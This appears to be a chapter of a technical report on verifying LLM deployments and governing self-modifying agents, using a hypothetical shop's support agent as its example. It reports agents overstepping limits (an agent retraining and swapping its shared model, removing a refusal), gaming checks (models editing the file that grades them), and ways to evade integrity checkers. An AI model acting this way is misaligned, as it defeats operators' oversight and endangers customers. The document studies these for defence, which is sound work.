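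Copies of a model with the same configuration can give different outputs because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests are being processed. The difference usually doesn't matter, but occasionally it changes which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same input at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

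The method measures how far the provider's output differs from that of a trusted copy of the model, instead of requiring an exact match. The provider and the tester agree on a random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The tester feeds the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy and computes which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. Where they differ, the tester computes how far the provider's token fell short of the trusted copy's choice. Rounding mostly produces small shortfalls, while a wrong configuration produces more and larger ones.

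This was enough to detect a 4-bit copy of a model almost perfectly from about 300 tokens of output (a few paragraphs of text). Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. When the researchers accepted several kinds of chip as honest, an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect in one model, because honest services already differed from each other by about as much.

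The method needs no shared seed at temperature zero, so a customer can use it without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Groq's answers were close to the reference model's. SiliconFlow's looked like those of a mildly compressed model, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this explains much of the difference, so the test detected a changed configuration even though the model was probably the right one.

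A dishonest provider could still run the proper model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. The tester also needs the weights, so outsiders can't check a closed model this way.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, drop the shared seed and work from ordinary answers at the provider's usual settings. For each answer, they add up how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model and compare the total with what that model's own answers would give:

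z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Legitimate choices, such as a higher temperature, shift the scores of all the answers together. So the test finds the temperature that best centres the scores, then counts the answers that are still surprising, with a z above 3. Answers from another model tend to remain surprising at any temperature. The researchers set the permitted count by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setting, the test raised an alarm at eight surprising answers out of 200.

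The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the claimed model. The researchers then simulated cheating by mixing real answers from cheaper models into the claimed model's answers. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Two earlier tests, set up to tolerate the same legitimate variation, detected nothing in the main short-answer comparisons. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

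The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When it supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it 33% of the time on short answers from one provider. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights also passed the test on short answers.

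One endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These failures are false alarms for a customer worried about model substitution, but they are useful to an operator who wants to know whether anybody has added to its prompt.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) raises the same question about which changes should count. Its test flagged 78% of cases in which the model was different, but only 8% of those in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. It also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed. Customers cared about that kind of change when Anthropic made one to Claude Code in March 2026.

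### Monitoring one service over time

Operators often don't have the weights of the model they use, so they can't compare the service with a trusted copy, but they can compare its current outputs with those from a month earlier. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is useful. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

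The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible token. Some services return them on request. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities for one token of output. They averaged the readings to reduce noise and looked for sudden, lasting shifts.

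In Chauvin and colleagues' tests on their own models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Adapters were harder to detect because, in those tests, they changed the model hundreds or thousands of times less than the same number of steps of full training. On the commercial services, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

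Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and return stored values. A shift in the log probabilities doesn't show whether the weights, the system prompt or the hardware changed.

The method in the 2026 paper needs only the model's output text. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding differences between requests determine which one appears. A very small change to the model breaks the tie, so only one of the two tokens still appears. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to zero for any other. One tied prompt can therefore be more useful for detecting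 a change than thousands of random prompts.

To find such questions, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using five prompts where they could find that many, and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

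Tied prompts might even reveal DIB-Bench's triggered system prompt, because its hidden instruction was always in the model's input. This is only a guess, since the controlled tests of the method changed weights, not prompts.

### When output tests are worth running

While Fennel runs its own model, it should rely on hashes rather than output tests to find changed files, because hashes are faster and don't depend on choosing the right prompt. Output tests are still useful for checking that an approved configuration works.

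Suppose Fennel moves its open model to a hosting provider to save money. Fennel can no longer inspect the files, so output tests become much more valuable. An hourly check with tied prompts costs very little, so there is little reason not to run one. Fennel could also audit the service each month with 200 real customer questions, which the provider would struggle to distinguish from normal traffic. The audit would need a machine that can hold the 140 GB of weights, and Mei and colleagues tested their method only on models of about 30 billion parameters.

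If the test raises an alarm, Fennel should read the provider's changelog, ask the provider what happened and rerun its own support conversations. It shouldn't accuse the provider right away, because a new chip or an updated template can affect outputs much as a new model would. If the test raises no alarm, Fennel shouldn't assume that the configuration is the same. The provider may have switched to a closely related model, or the test may have been too small to detect the change.

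If Fennel used a closed model, it could run the hourly check and its own conversations but not the comparison with trusted weights. Those conversations should include cases where a change would cost the most money, such as a customer asking for a $200 refund. The payment company could sensibly send Fennel's agent the same request now and then as a test, which needs no statistics.

None of these tests is a good substitute for inspecting the files when only an attacker knows the trigger phrase. The payment company would need Fennel to show it the prompt and the template, along with attestation evidence that the agent is running them.

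## Components that learn or rewrite themselves

Fennel's signed manifest leaves out the agent's memory file because the agent rewrites it every day. Any other component that changes while the agent works has the same problem, including the model's weights if the agent can train or edit them.

### Why a fixed hash stops being useful

When a file is supposed to change, Fennel can learn almost nothing from a new hash, because a genuine note about a toaster and a planted note about refund limits both change the hash.

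Fennel could sign the program that writes the notes instead. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes an agent that modifies itself with one equation:

xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

xₜ is everything the agent has loaded at time t, uₜ is the request it receives, eₜ is feedback from its surroundings and aₜ is its action. M is the software that turns all of these into the agent's next state. Fennel can sign the starting state and M, but the state a week later also depends on that week's customers. Two shops could start with identical signed files on Monday and have agents that behave differently by Friday, even though every signed part still passes its check.

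Drift is gradual change away from the approved version. Tallam expects it to come mostly from small updates that each seem reasonable but add up to behaviour nobody authorised. For example, Fennel's agent might note that a customer was pleased to get a refund quickly. After 200 such notes, it might stop looking up orders before issuing refunds.

How well Fennel can notice and undo a change like this depends on the component. Text files are the easiest to inspect and the model's own weights are the hardest.

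### Files in which an agent describes itself

Some agents load, and can edit, a file that describes their character and working style. Tallam gives the example of Aineko, a live agent with editable character files, several layers of memory and internet access. A reviewer can compare two versions of such a file line by line and restore the older one in seconds.

The edits also take effect quickly. An agent that writes "be decisive" in a file it always loads may behave differently in its next session, whereas a person who makes the same resolution usually takes a while to change.

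*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested the effect of letting agents revise such text. The researchers gave groups of programming agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and had them work on contest problems. Some agents had to keep their values as written, while others could revise them after each round. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores among six groups was three times as wide with fixed values as with revisable ones. In a preliminary reading, the researchers also found that the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task.

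This suggests that an agent's edits can erode deliberate differences. If Fennel wrote "take care with refunds" in an editable file, an agent might gradually rewrite the line into tips for closing conversations faster. The researchers kept one set of rules outside the agents' control throughout, and Fennel should do the same with its refund limit.

### Memory notes and skills

Persistent memory has already reached consumer products, including the Google service described earlier. Fennel can read every note its agent writes, but a note's effect is hard to predict. One of 3,000 notes may never be loaded again, while another may enter the model's input in every conversation about refunds. The harness selects which notes to load, so a reviewer would need to know how it searches as well as what the notes contain.

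People other than the owner can also influence what an agent remembers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave agents persistent memory, email accounts and command-line access. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some trying to cause trouble. The paper's eleven cases include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners. If an agent also saves such a request to memory, the request can affect sessions in which the person who made it takes no part.

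An agent can also save a successful method as a skill. Suppose Fennel's agent works out how to handle an order split across two parcels, then writes down the steps and a short script. An engineer can read both and run the script on test orders. This makes the skill easier to check than a note like "this customer is impatient", but the agent may write skills faster than the engineer can read them.

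Reading a skill doesn't show whether it changes what the agent does. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a skill may recommend what the agent would have done anyway. The survey counts a change as self-improvement only if the agent keeps it, uses it in later work and then does better than the earlier version under comparable conditions. Fennel could check for harm the same way, by running test conversations with and without the new skill.

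Some research agents also edit their harness. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), an agent rewrote its own program and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of real programming problems. An engineer can review such edits like any other code, but the harness also contains the agent's restrictions. If Fennel's agent could edit its harness, a careless attempt to improve it might remove the check on customers' names or stop the logging.

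### Adapters and base weights

Training an adapter produces a file of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Fennel could see that the contractor's adapter had changed, but it would have to test the agent to find out what the change did. It could restore the base model by removing the adapter. If an agent changed the base weights directly, though, Fennel could undo the change only if it had kept the old file or an exact record of the edit.

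Much of the software for this already exists. vLLM can replace an adapter on a running server under the same name. *SIA-W* is a research system that first improves an agent's harness and then trains the model's weights on feedback from the task. On a legal benchmark, combining the two scored 16 percentage points higher than changing the harness alone. Gains that large would give operators a good reason to allow weight changes.

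*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that routinely edits its own weights. The agent works for a period called a "day", then spends a "night" studying records of practice tasks and testing possible edits to its weights. The next day's work and the next night's edits both start from whatever weights the agent has at the end of the night. If the agent starts with approved weights, four nights could produce four new versions, each built on the one before, and a fault in the first could carry into the rest.

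These are research systems. None of the commercial products described so far lets an agent change its own weights in this way.

Tallam offers a rough score for how hard each component is to govern:

load = how often it changes × its effect on behaviour × (1 − how reversible it is) / (how observable it is + 0.05)

Each property has a value between 0 and 1.

| Component | Changes | Effect | Reversible | Observable | Load |
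|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights and adapters | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values by judgment and presents them as an illustration. The reversibility value for weights seems too low for an operator that keeps copies. Fennel can reload 140 GB of saved weights in minutes. If reversibility is 0.90 instead of 0.10, the load for weights falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and memory becomes the hardest component on the list. A saved copy of the memory file is also easy to reload, but Fennel then loses notes it may need.

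### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

In a small experiment, Tallam tested what happens when an operator restores an agent's self-description but leaves its memory unchanged. The original description specified careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited one specified short, decisive answers with few caveats. In a training phase, the agent with the edited description interacted with simulated users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which of these interactions to store.

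The agent then answered five ambiguous business questions, including one about installing a security patch with incomplete information and one about a suspicious payment. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored them for the decisive style (the trait score) and for how well they fitted the description in use at the time.

| Condition | Trait score | Fit with current description |
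|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description brought the trait score only part of the way back. The share of the change that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had returned to its original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that restoring the text had no effect. About two thirds of the change in behaviour remained, even though the visible file had been restored.

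A check of Fennel's system prompt could mislead in the same way. Suppose somebody edits the prompt to make the agent quick and generous, and Fennel restores the signed version a week later. The prompt's hash is correct again, but the agent still loads a week of notes about customers who liked quick refunds.

The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from five questions and one model family, which also included the judge. The judge may have the same standard for a decisive answer as the tested model, and a different judge might have scored the restored agent at 4 or 6.

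The experiment also can't show that the edited description affected the notes. The simulated users kept rewarding speed, and Tallam didn't test an agent with the original description on the same users. That agent might have stored similar notes and also scored 5.4. Either way, the practical result for an operator would be the same.

A pilot in April 2026 addressed some of these concerns. It ran GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each of ten tasks. Instead of using a judge, it used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure the distance from the original agent's answer. By this measure, 0.78 of the change remained for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

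These ratios are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 short notes on unrelated technical questions. The agent hadn't written them, and they contained no preference for speed. Restoring the description but keeping the notes left answers about as far from the original as the edited description alone did (0.149 against 0.153 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.145 against 0.130 for Claude Haiku). Tallam acknowledges that adding any text to the model's input might shift its answers this much. A larger planned study includes one condition with cleared memory and another with neutral filler text of the same length.

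In a system like this, only the description and the memory have changed, so restoring both gives the model exactly the same input as before. We therefore know without an experiment that the original behaviour will return, apart from random variation.

### What a rollback has to include

Fennel should therefore save the memory file every night, along with its hash and the manifest version in use. Then, if it restores a prompt from 1 March, it can also restore the notes from that date.

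This also makes the agent forget useful things. A customer who was promised a new toaster on 4 March will have to explain everything again. Fennel can reduce this problem by storing promises and payments in its order system, where the agent can look them up, and using the memory file only for things it can do without.

The harness can instead label each note with the manifest in force when the agent wrote it. Fennel could then set aside only the notes from the bad week, and an employee could read them and restore the harmless ones. The harness has to attach the labels itself, since an agent that can edit its notes could otherwise change the labels too.

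Labels work less well once the agent reuses its notes. It might merge a note from the bad week with one from February, write a skill based on both, or send a summary to a colleague who adds it to the help pages. A merged note should keep the labels of all its sources, but the labels won't carry over when the text is emailed to a colleague.

Tallam calls this a ratchet. The longer an operator waits, the more components contain traces of the change, and the less restoring the prompt achieves. If Fennel also trained an adapter on that week's conversations, it would need to restore the adapter as well. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing component changes. If the weights change every night, a monthly review would come after about thirty versions.

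### Updates that fit inside a 4-bit file

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make the original weights fully recoverable while the model keeps learning. It starts from the fact that compression discards information. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so each code stands for an interval of possible weights.

In a simplified example, one code stands for 0.20 and its neighbours for 0.10 and 0.30, so any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. An update can move the weight the model uses from 0.20 to 0.23, and rounding it again still gives the same code. Across billions of weights, these small movements can store new facts without changing any of the codes in the released file.

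The method keeps every weight inside its interval with this formula:

new weight = released weight + M × tanh(z)

Training can set z to any number, but tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, and M is small enough that the new weight stays within its interval. To get the released file back, the software must round with the release's original scales, which are multipliers shared by groups of weights. If it calculated new scales from the updated weights, some codes could change.

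Updated versions of published 4-bit Qwen3 and Gemma models recalled between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. The largest test used a 27-billion-parameter model that the researchers had compressed themselves. All 24 billion weights covered by the method rounded back to their original codes. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model.

The guarantee failed in two long runs on a smaller model. In each, one weight out of 1.4 billion had left its interval after the sixth update. The researchers found these errors because they compared every code instead of relying on the formula.

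Each update also uses up some of the room left in the intervals. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated that all updates over its lifetime could store between 2.3 and 3.4 times as much in total as the first update alone. Later updates overwrote earlier ones. After five more updates, the model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first, or 84.8% when each round of training repeated some of the earlier material.

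When little room is left, the operator can round the updated weights to a new 4-bit file and start again. In the experiments, this rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. The new file is a new release, so it needs a new hash and new tests.

This would let Fennel teach the model this year's product range and still recover the developer's exact file at any time. But a check that rounds the weights before hashing them passes with or without the update, even though the updated model behaves differently. In one series of six updates, the first alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues say that test results for the released model don't carry over to the updated one.

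The update file therefore needs its own row and hash in the signed manifest, and Fennel has to test the model with the update loaded. The script that checks the graphics processor's memory each night, described earlier, should likewise hash the weights in the form the model uses. If it first converted them back to their released 4-bit form, an intruder could hide an update inside the intervals. The method is not limited to facts, so such an update could in principle change how the agent handles refunds.

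### A maintenance agent that replaced its own model

Fennel chooses when to apply an update like that, but in an experiment by the AI security company Irregular, an agent made the choice itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a system in which two instances of one open model loaded the same weights file. One instance powered a programming agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

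Companies that host their own models may well have this arrangement, since running one capable model for everything is cheaper than running several. Fennel would have it if its engineers used a programming agent based on the same 70-billion-parameter model as the support agent.

The application translated ordinary English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. The model had never seen kelp and initially got 0% of the test queries right. Irregular told the programming agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The task didn't mention training, weights or deploying a new model, but the agent had access to the application's code, test tools, training tools and weights, and could deploy a new model.

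The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and replaced it with the new version. The application and every later instance of the programming agent then ran on the new weights.

How often agents proposed training depended strongly on the conditions. They did so more often when they had the tools and weights for it, and less often when the application offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models sometimes proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so proposals are a poor guide to how many systems would end up with a new model.

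Irregular also examined what such an update can do besides the repair. In one experiment, the updated model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, the update removed a refusal learned in earlier training. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared weights. At Fennel, a repair to one internal tool could make the support agent reveal a customer's address, and the support team might not know that anyone had changed the model.

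The experiment made this outcome easy. Further training is a sensible remedy for a model that doesn't know a language, and few companies would give a maintenance agent both the training tools and the power to deploy the result. The findings show that an ordinary request can lead an agent to replace a model under those conditions, but not how common the conditions are. If Fennel's servers accept only weights listed in the signed manifest, and the agent can't sign manifests, the servers would refuse the new file at the next restart.

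### A model that edited its own weights

Irregular's agent used standard training tools. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a model can improve itself without those tools, by editing its weights directly.

The researchers used four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Each model received its own weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. It could write code to read and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers before and after an edit. The software blocked ordinary training. In a second task, the researchers overwrote a small block of a copy's weights with random numbers and asked the undamaged model to repair the copy.

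| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing the damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Its edits left it unable to solve any test problem, and it withdrew them | Stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

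The model made its gain of 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it hadn't seen, answering each one eight times. The gain came from a series of eight sessions in which the software tested each edit once on reserved problems and the model then decided whether to keep it. The model submitted edits in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Two of the three edits made it significantly more accurate, one by 4.0 points and the other by 6.6.

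Much of this gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. The unedited model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 80.5% of its answers were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The best edit reduced the number of unfinished answers, which is an improvement but doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics.

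Fan and colleagues started each of eight consecutive sessions from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one. The edits therefore did not build on each other, though the paper's description of the model as getting better over the sessions could suggest that they did. The experiment is more like eight separate attempts than a model that improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve further. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, whose edits carry over from night to night, comes closer to the latter.

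The comparison between sizes is also less clear than it looks in the table. The smaller models had one session each on their own weights, while the 27-billion-parameter model had several. At the answer-length limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model tested an edit and withdrew it. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which left time for more tests. Still, the smaller models behaved very differently from the largest. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights and kept guessing after their tests went badly. The largest model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that its tests didn't support.

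In the repair task, the model found the damaged part and limited its extreme values without seeing the original numbers. The repaired copy recovered more than half of the undamaged model's accuracy. It also worked on image problems, although the model had tested the repair only on text. The model had also changed 19 undamaged parts, and without those changes the repair would have reached 55.0% instead of 33.0%. The repaired copy would fail an integrity check against the approved file, because its weights matched neither that file nor the damaged one. An operator with a clean copy should reload it, which restores all of the accuracy and the correct hash.

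Edits like these are easier to examine than ordinary training in one respect, because each is a short program that specifies which weights it changes. An engineer could read the program in a minute and undo the edit from a saved copy. Predicting the edit's effect is harder, as Microsoft's seven-neuron backdoor showed.

### Ability, opportunity and intent

These experiments support different conclusions about whether an agent can change its own model, whether it gets the chance, and why it would.

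The work by Fan and colleagues mainly shows that a 27-billion-parameter open model can improve itself with modest resources. The sessions behind its largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. Operators should therefore no longer assume that only a large laboratory's model could do this. It is much less clear how far the ability goes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but that nobody has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

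Whether an agent has the opportunity to install a new model depends on the access its operator gives it. Without write access to the weights, an agent as capable as the one Irregular tested could have recommended a new model but not installed it.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about intent. Fan and colleagues instructed the model to edit itself. Irregular's agent chose to change the model without being told to, which matters to anyone who writes instructions for agents, but it was trying to fix an application. Agents proposed training less often when the application had a clear fix, which is consistent with looking for a practical repair. A test of intent would have to look for signs that an agent wanted to protect its goals or avoid correction. Such an agent might change the model when the task didn't require it, choose training data unrelated to the fault, or hide what it had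 done.

Fennel can restrict an agent's access without first determining its intent. Whether the agent has made an honest mistake, been tricked by a customer or developed goals of its own, it would need write access to the weights and a way to load them onto a server. The support agent never needs either, so Fennel can deny it both. Fennel can also run the programming agent on a separate copy of the model, so that repairing the support agent's weights doesn't also change the programming agent.

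The programming agent may have a legitimate reason to train a model. Fennel can let it save the new weights in a folder that no server loads from, so they can't affect a customer unless somebody approves them.

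## Approving changes to a system that keeps changing

Suppose Fennel's programming agent has trained a new version of the support model and saved it in that folder, while the support agent has written forty notes since yesterday. Somebody has to decide which of these changes reach customers. Requiring a person to approve every change slows the agent's learning and tires the approvers, but without any approval Fennel would soon be running an agent it has never tested.

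Researchers have proposed several ways to handle this, which differ mainly in what a person signs.

| Approach | What a person approves | What can then change without a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Each exact version | Nothing |
| Test every change | The test and an acceptable error rate | Anything that passes the test |
| Fix the authority | A list of permissions | The agent's knowledge, skills and weights |
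| Tie authority to evidence | A maximum, and rules for what the evidence must show | The permissions themselves, below the maximum |

### Freezing each version

The simplest policy is to load nothing new until people have approved it. The agent can still write notes, and a copy of the model can still train, but customers get the version that Fennel last signed. The hashes, signatures and attestation described earlier then work without exceptions, because one manifest describes the whole running agent.

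Approving each new version takes staff time and delays improvements. Suppose two people spend two hours each on every version. Approving one each night would take 1,460 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job. Approving one a month would take only 48 hours a year, but a lesson the agent learned on the 2nd wouldn't reach customers until the end of the month. Live trials take even longer. Fennel's staged release needed about ten days to detect a three-point drop in resolved conversations, so Fennel could try at most 36 versions a year one at a time.

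Delay can also be dangerous, since corrections wait in the same queue as improvements. If the agent has just learned that a toaster can catch fire, Fennel wants that note in use tonight. Freezing the agent also doesn't stop its surroundings from changing. An agent approved in June may face questions in December about products that its tests never covered, even though every hash is still correct.

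Freezing suits weights better than notes because weights take a lot of work to test, nobody can read them, and most operators can wait a month for new ones. With a method like In-Cell Learning, Fennel could keep running the approved model and hold each update in a separate file until somebody had tested it.

### Admitting only changes that pass a test

Fennel could instead let software decide, by accepting a change only if there is good statistical evidence for it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a design of this kind called SEA, from a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It has four layers:

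1. A base model, which never changes
2. A small adapter, which the system adjusts as it works
3. A harness with numbered versions, including the system prompt, tool definitions, step limits and memory
4. A controller outside the agent, which accepts or rejects changes to the adapter and harness

The adapter in the reported runs was a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible edit, rather than a file of extra weights. An engineer could read it in a few seconds.

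To judge a proposed harness, the controller runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It estimates the lowest plausible gain from the results, then subtracts a correction for how the edit may change the agent's future data. If the resulting figure is better than a small permitted loss, the controller accepts the edit. Otherwise it keeps the old harness. Every decision produces a record, which Sengupta calls a certificate.

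An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if somebody collects a fixed number of results and analyses them once. An agent that reviews its own results every night doesn't meet that condition. If Fennel looks ten times as the results come in, and stops as soon as one look seems significant, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate however often people look and whenever they stop.

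One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each result that the change makes a difference. The odds are set so that if the change does nothing, the bets make no money on average, and the tester's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Fennel can check the balance after every conversation. If it reaches $20, either the change has an effect or something with at most a 1 in 20 chance has happened.

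The agent may propose thousands of changes, so SEA also has a total error budget for all of them. If the budget is δ₀, the gate's k-th confirmation may use only:

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

The number 3.39 makes all the shares add up to δ₀, even if the list never ends. With a total budget of 5%, the first confirmation gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. In the gambling version, the tester would need $33 to confirm the first change and about $3,900 to confirm the tenth. Under this rule, it gets harder and harder for an agent to change itself, and Sengupta accepts that the gate may end up rejecting everything.

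SEA's guarantee is weaker than it looks from the mathematics. The published proofs behind it mostly assume that the learner doesn't influence the data, but a self-changing agent produces much of its own. Sengupta says it is only a conjecture that the combined guarantees still hold in that case. The correction for the edit's own effects also depends on a number that the system can't reliably estimate while it runs.

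### SEA's results on 52 programming tasks

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 real software faults. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the agent solved 29 with the surrounding software running but the algorithms off, and 34 with the algorithms on. With GLM 5.2, an open model, the number solved rose from 24 to 28. Sengupta ran each setting once.

Another run in the same paper suggests that chance could explain gains of this size. When Sengupta turned on only the gate for harness edits, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, more than the full system did. But the gate accepted no edits, so this was effectively the same agent that had solved 29 tasks in another run.

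Sengupta also switched that gate off for the full system, because one round of testing harness edits took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for all the other controllers together. The gains of 4 and 5 are therefore not evidence that an agent can improve by editing its harness through a statistical gate. According to the logs, they came mostly from better choice of strategy instructions and from tests the agent wrote for itself.

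A simpler check in SEA had a more encouraging result. Many of the agent's code edits were failing to apply, apparently because it had copied stray plus and minus signs from a list of changes. A programmer would probably have added a line to strip them out. SEA tested that repair on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them. This is only one case, but testing a plausible repair before adopting it takes little effort and needs no difficult statistics.

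Fennel would have to choose its score carefully, because a statistical gate limits how often the agent accepts changes that don't improve the score but doesn't restrict how the agent improves it. If the gate measured the share of conversations resolved, for example, an edit that made the agent grant every refund request might pass with strong evidence.

### Fixing the authority and letting the agent learn

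*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling an agent's permissions rather than its learning. The paper is mainly about robots that keep learning after they are sold, but the design also works for software.

The operator writes a contract that states the agent's purpose, what it must never do, the most it may do, who may update it and how auditors can check it. The contract's hash becomes the agent's public identity. The weights, notes and skills aren't part of the hash, so they can change every day without affecting it. For Fennel's agent, the contract might say this:

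- The agent may read the order of the customer it is talking to.
- It may refund up to $50 per order, to the original card.
- It may not change its tests, its logs or this contract.
- Any two of Fennel's three managers may widen these permissions.

A program that runs outside the model and that the agent can't edit checks each action against the contract before it happens. The agent or its operator can narrow the permissions without a signature. To widen them, the operator has to sign a request that contains the old contract's hash, the new contract, a reason, the time and a number that works only once. The new contract has a new hash, so outsiders can see that something has changed.

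A companion report by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, gives the argument as a theorem. Over a run of n checks:

P(the agent ever exceeds its permissions) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The terms on the right are the probabilities that the checker wrongly allows an action, that an action bypasses the checker, and that someone defeats the hash or signature. None of them depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that is completely mistaken about its limits might repeatedly propose forbidden actions, but these three probabilities would still limit its chance of carrying one out.

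The checker also has to look at combinations of actions. An agent that reads a secret and then sends a message over the internet can leak the secret, even if each action is fine on its own. For example, Fennel's agent is allowed to read a customer's address and to search help pages on an outside server, so the checker must detect whether the address appears in the search query.

### Checking effects instead of names

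In the experiments, small open models had to repair faulty code and were repeatedly told that their repair was still failing. Without the checker, two 7-billion-parameter models tried to edit the file that graded their work, one in 27% of runs and the other in 31%. On its hardest task of this kind, each model tried this in all 12 runs. With the checker on, none of these edits went through.

Qin and colleagues then attacked the checker. They took four forbidden effects, such as reading a secret or altering a log, and disguised each in eight ways, which gave 32 attacks.

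| How the checker decides | Attacks it wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| By the action's name or stated purpose | 75% |
| By searching the action's text for forbidden terms | 50% |
| By working out which file the stated path leads to | 25% |
| By tracing which file the program opens as it runs | 0% |

The improvement is large because an agent can label an edit "update value" whatever file it touches, but it can't change the file without opening it. The perfect score needs more caution, because each checker did equally well on all four effects, so the 32 attacks effectively test only eight disguises. The researchers also built the tracer after learning which disguises had beaten the weaker checkers. The tracer watches only files that the program itself opens, and would need extending to cover other programs that the agent starts.

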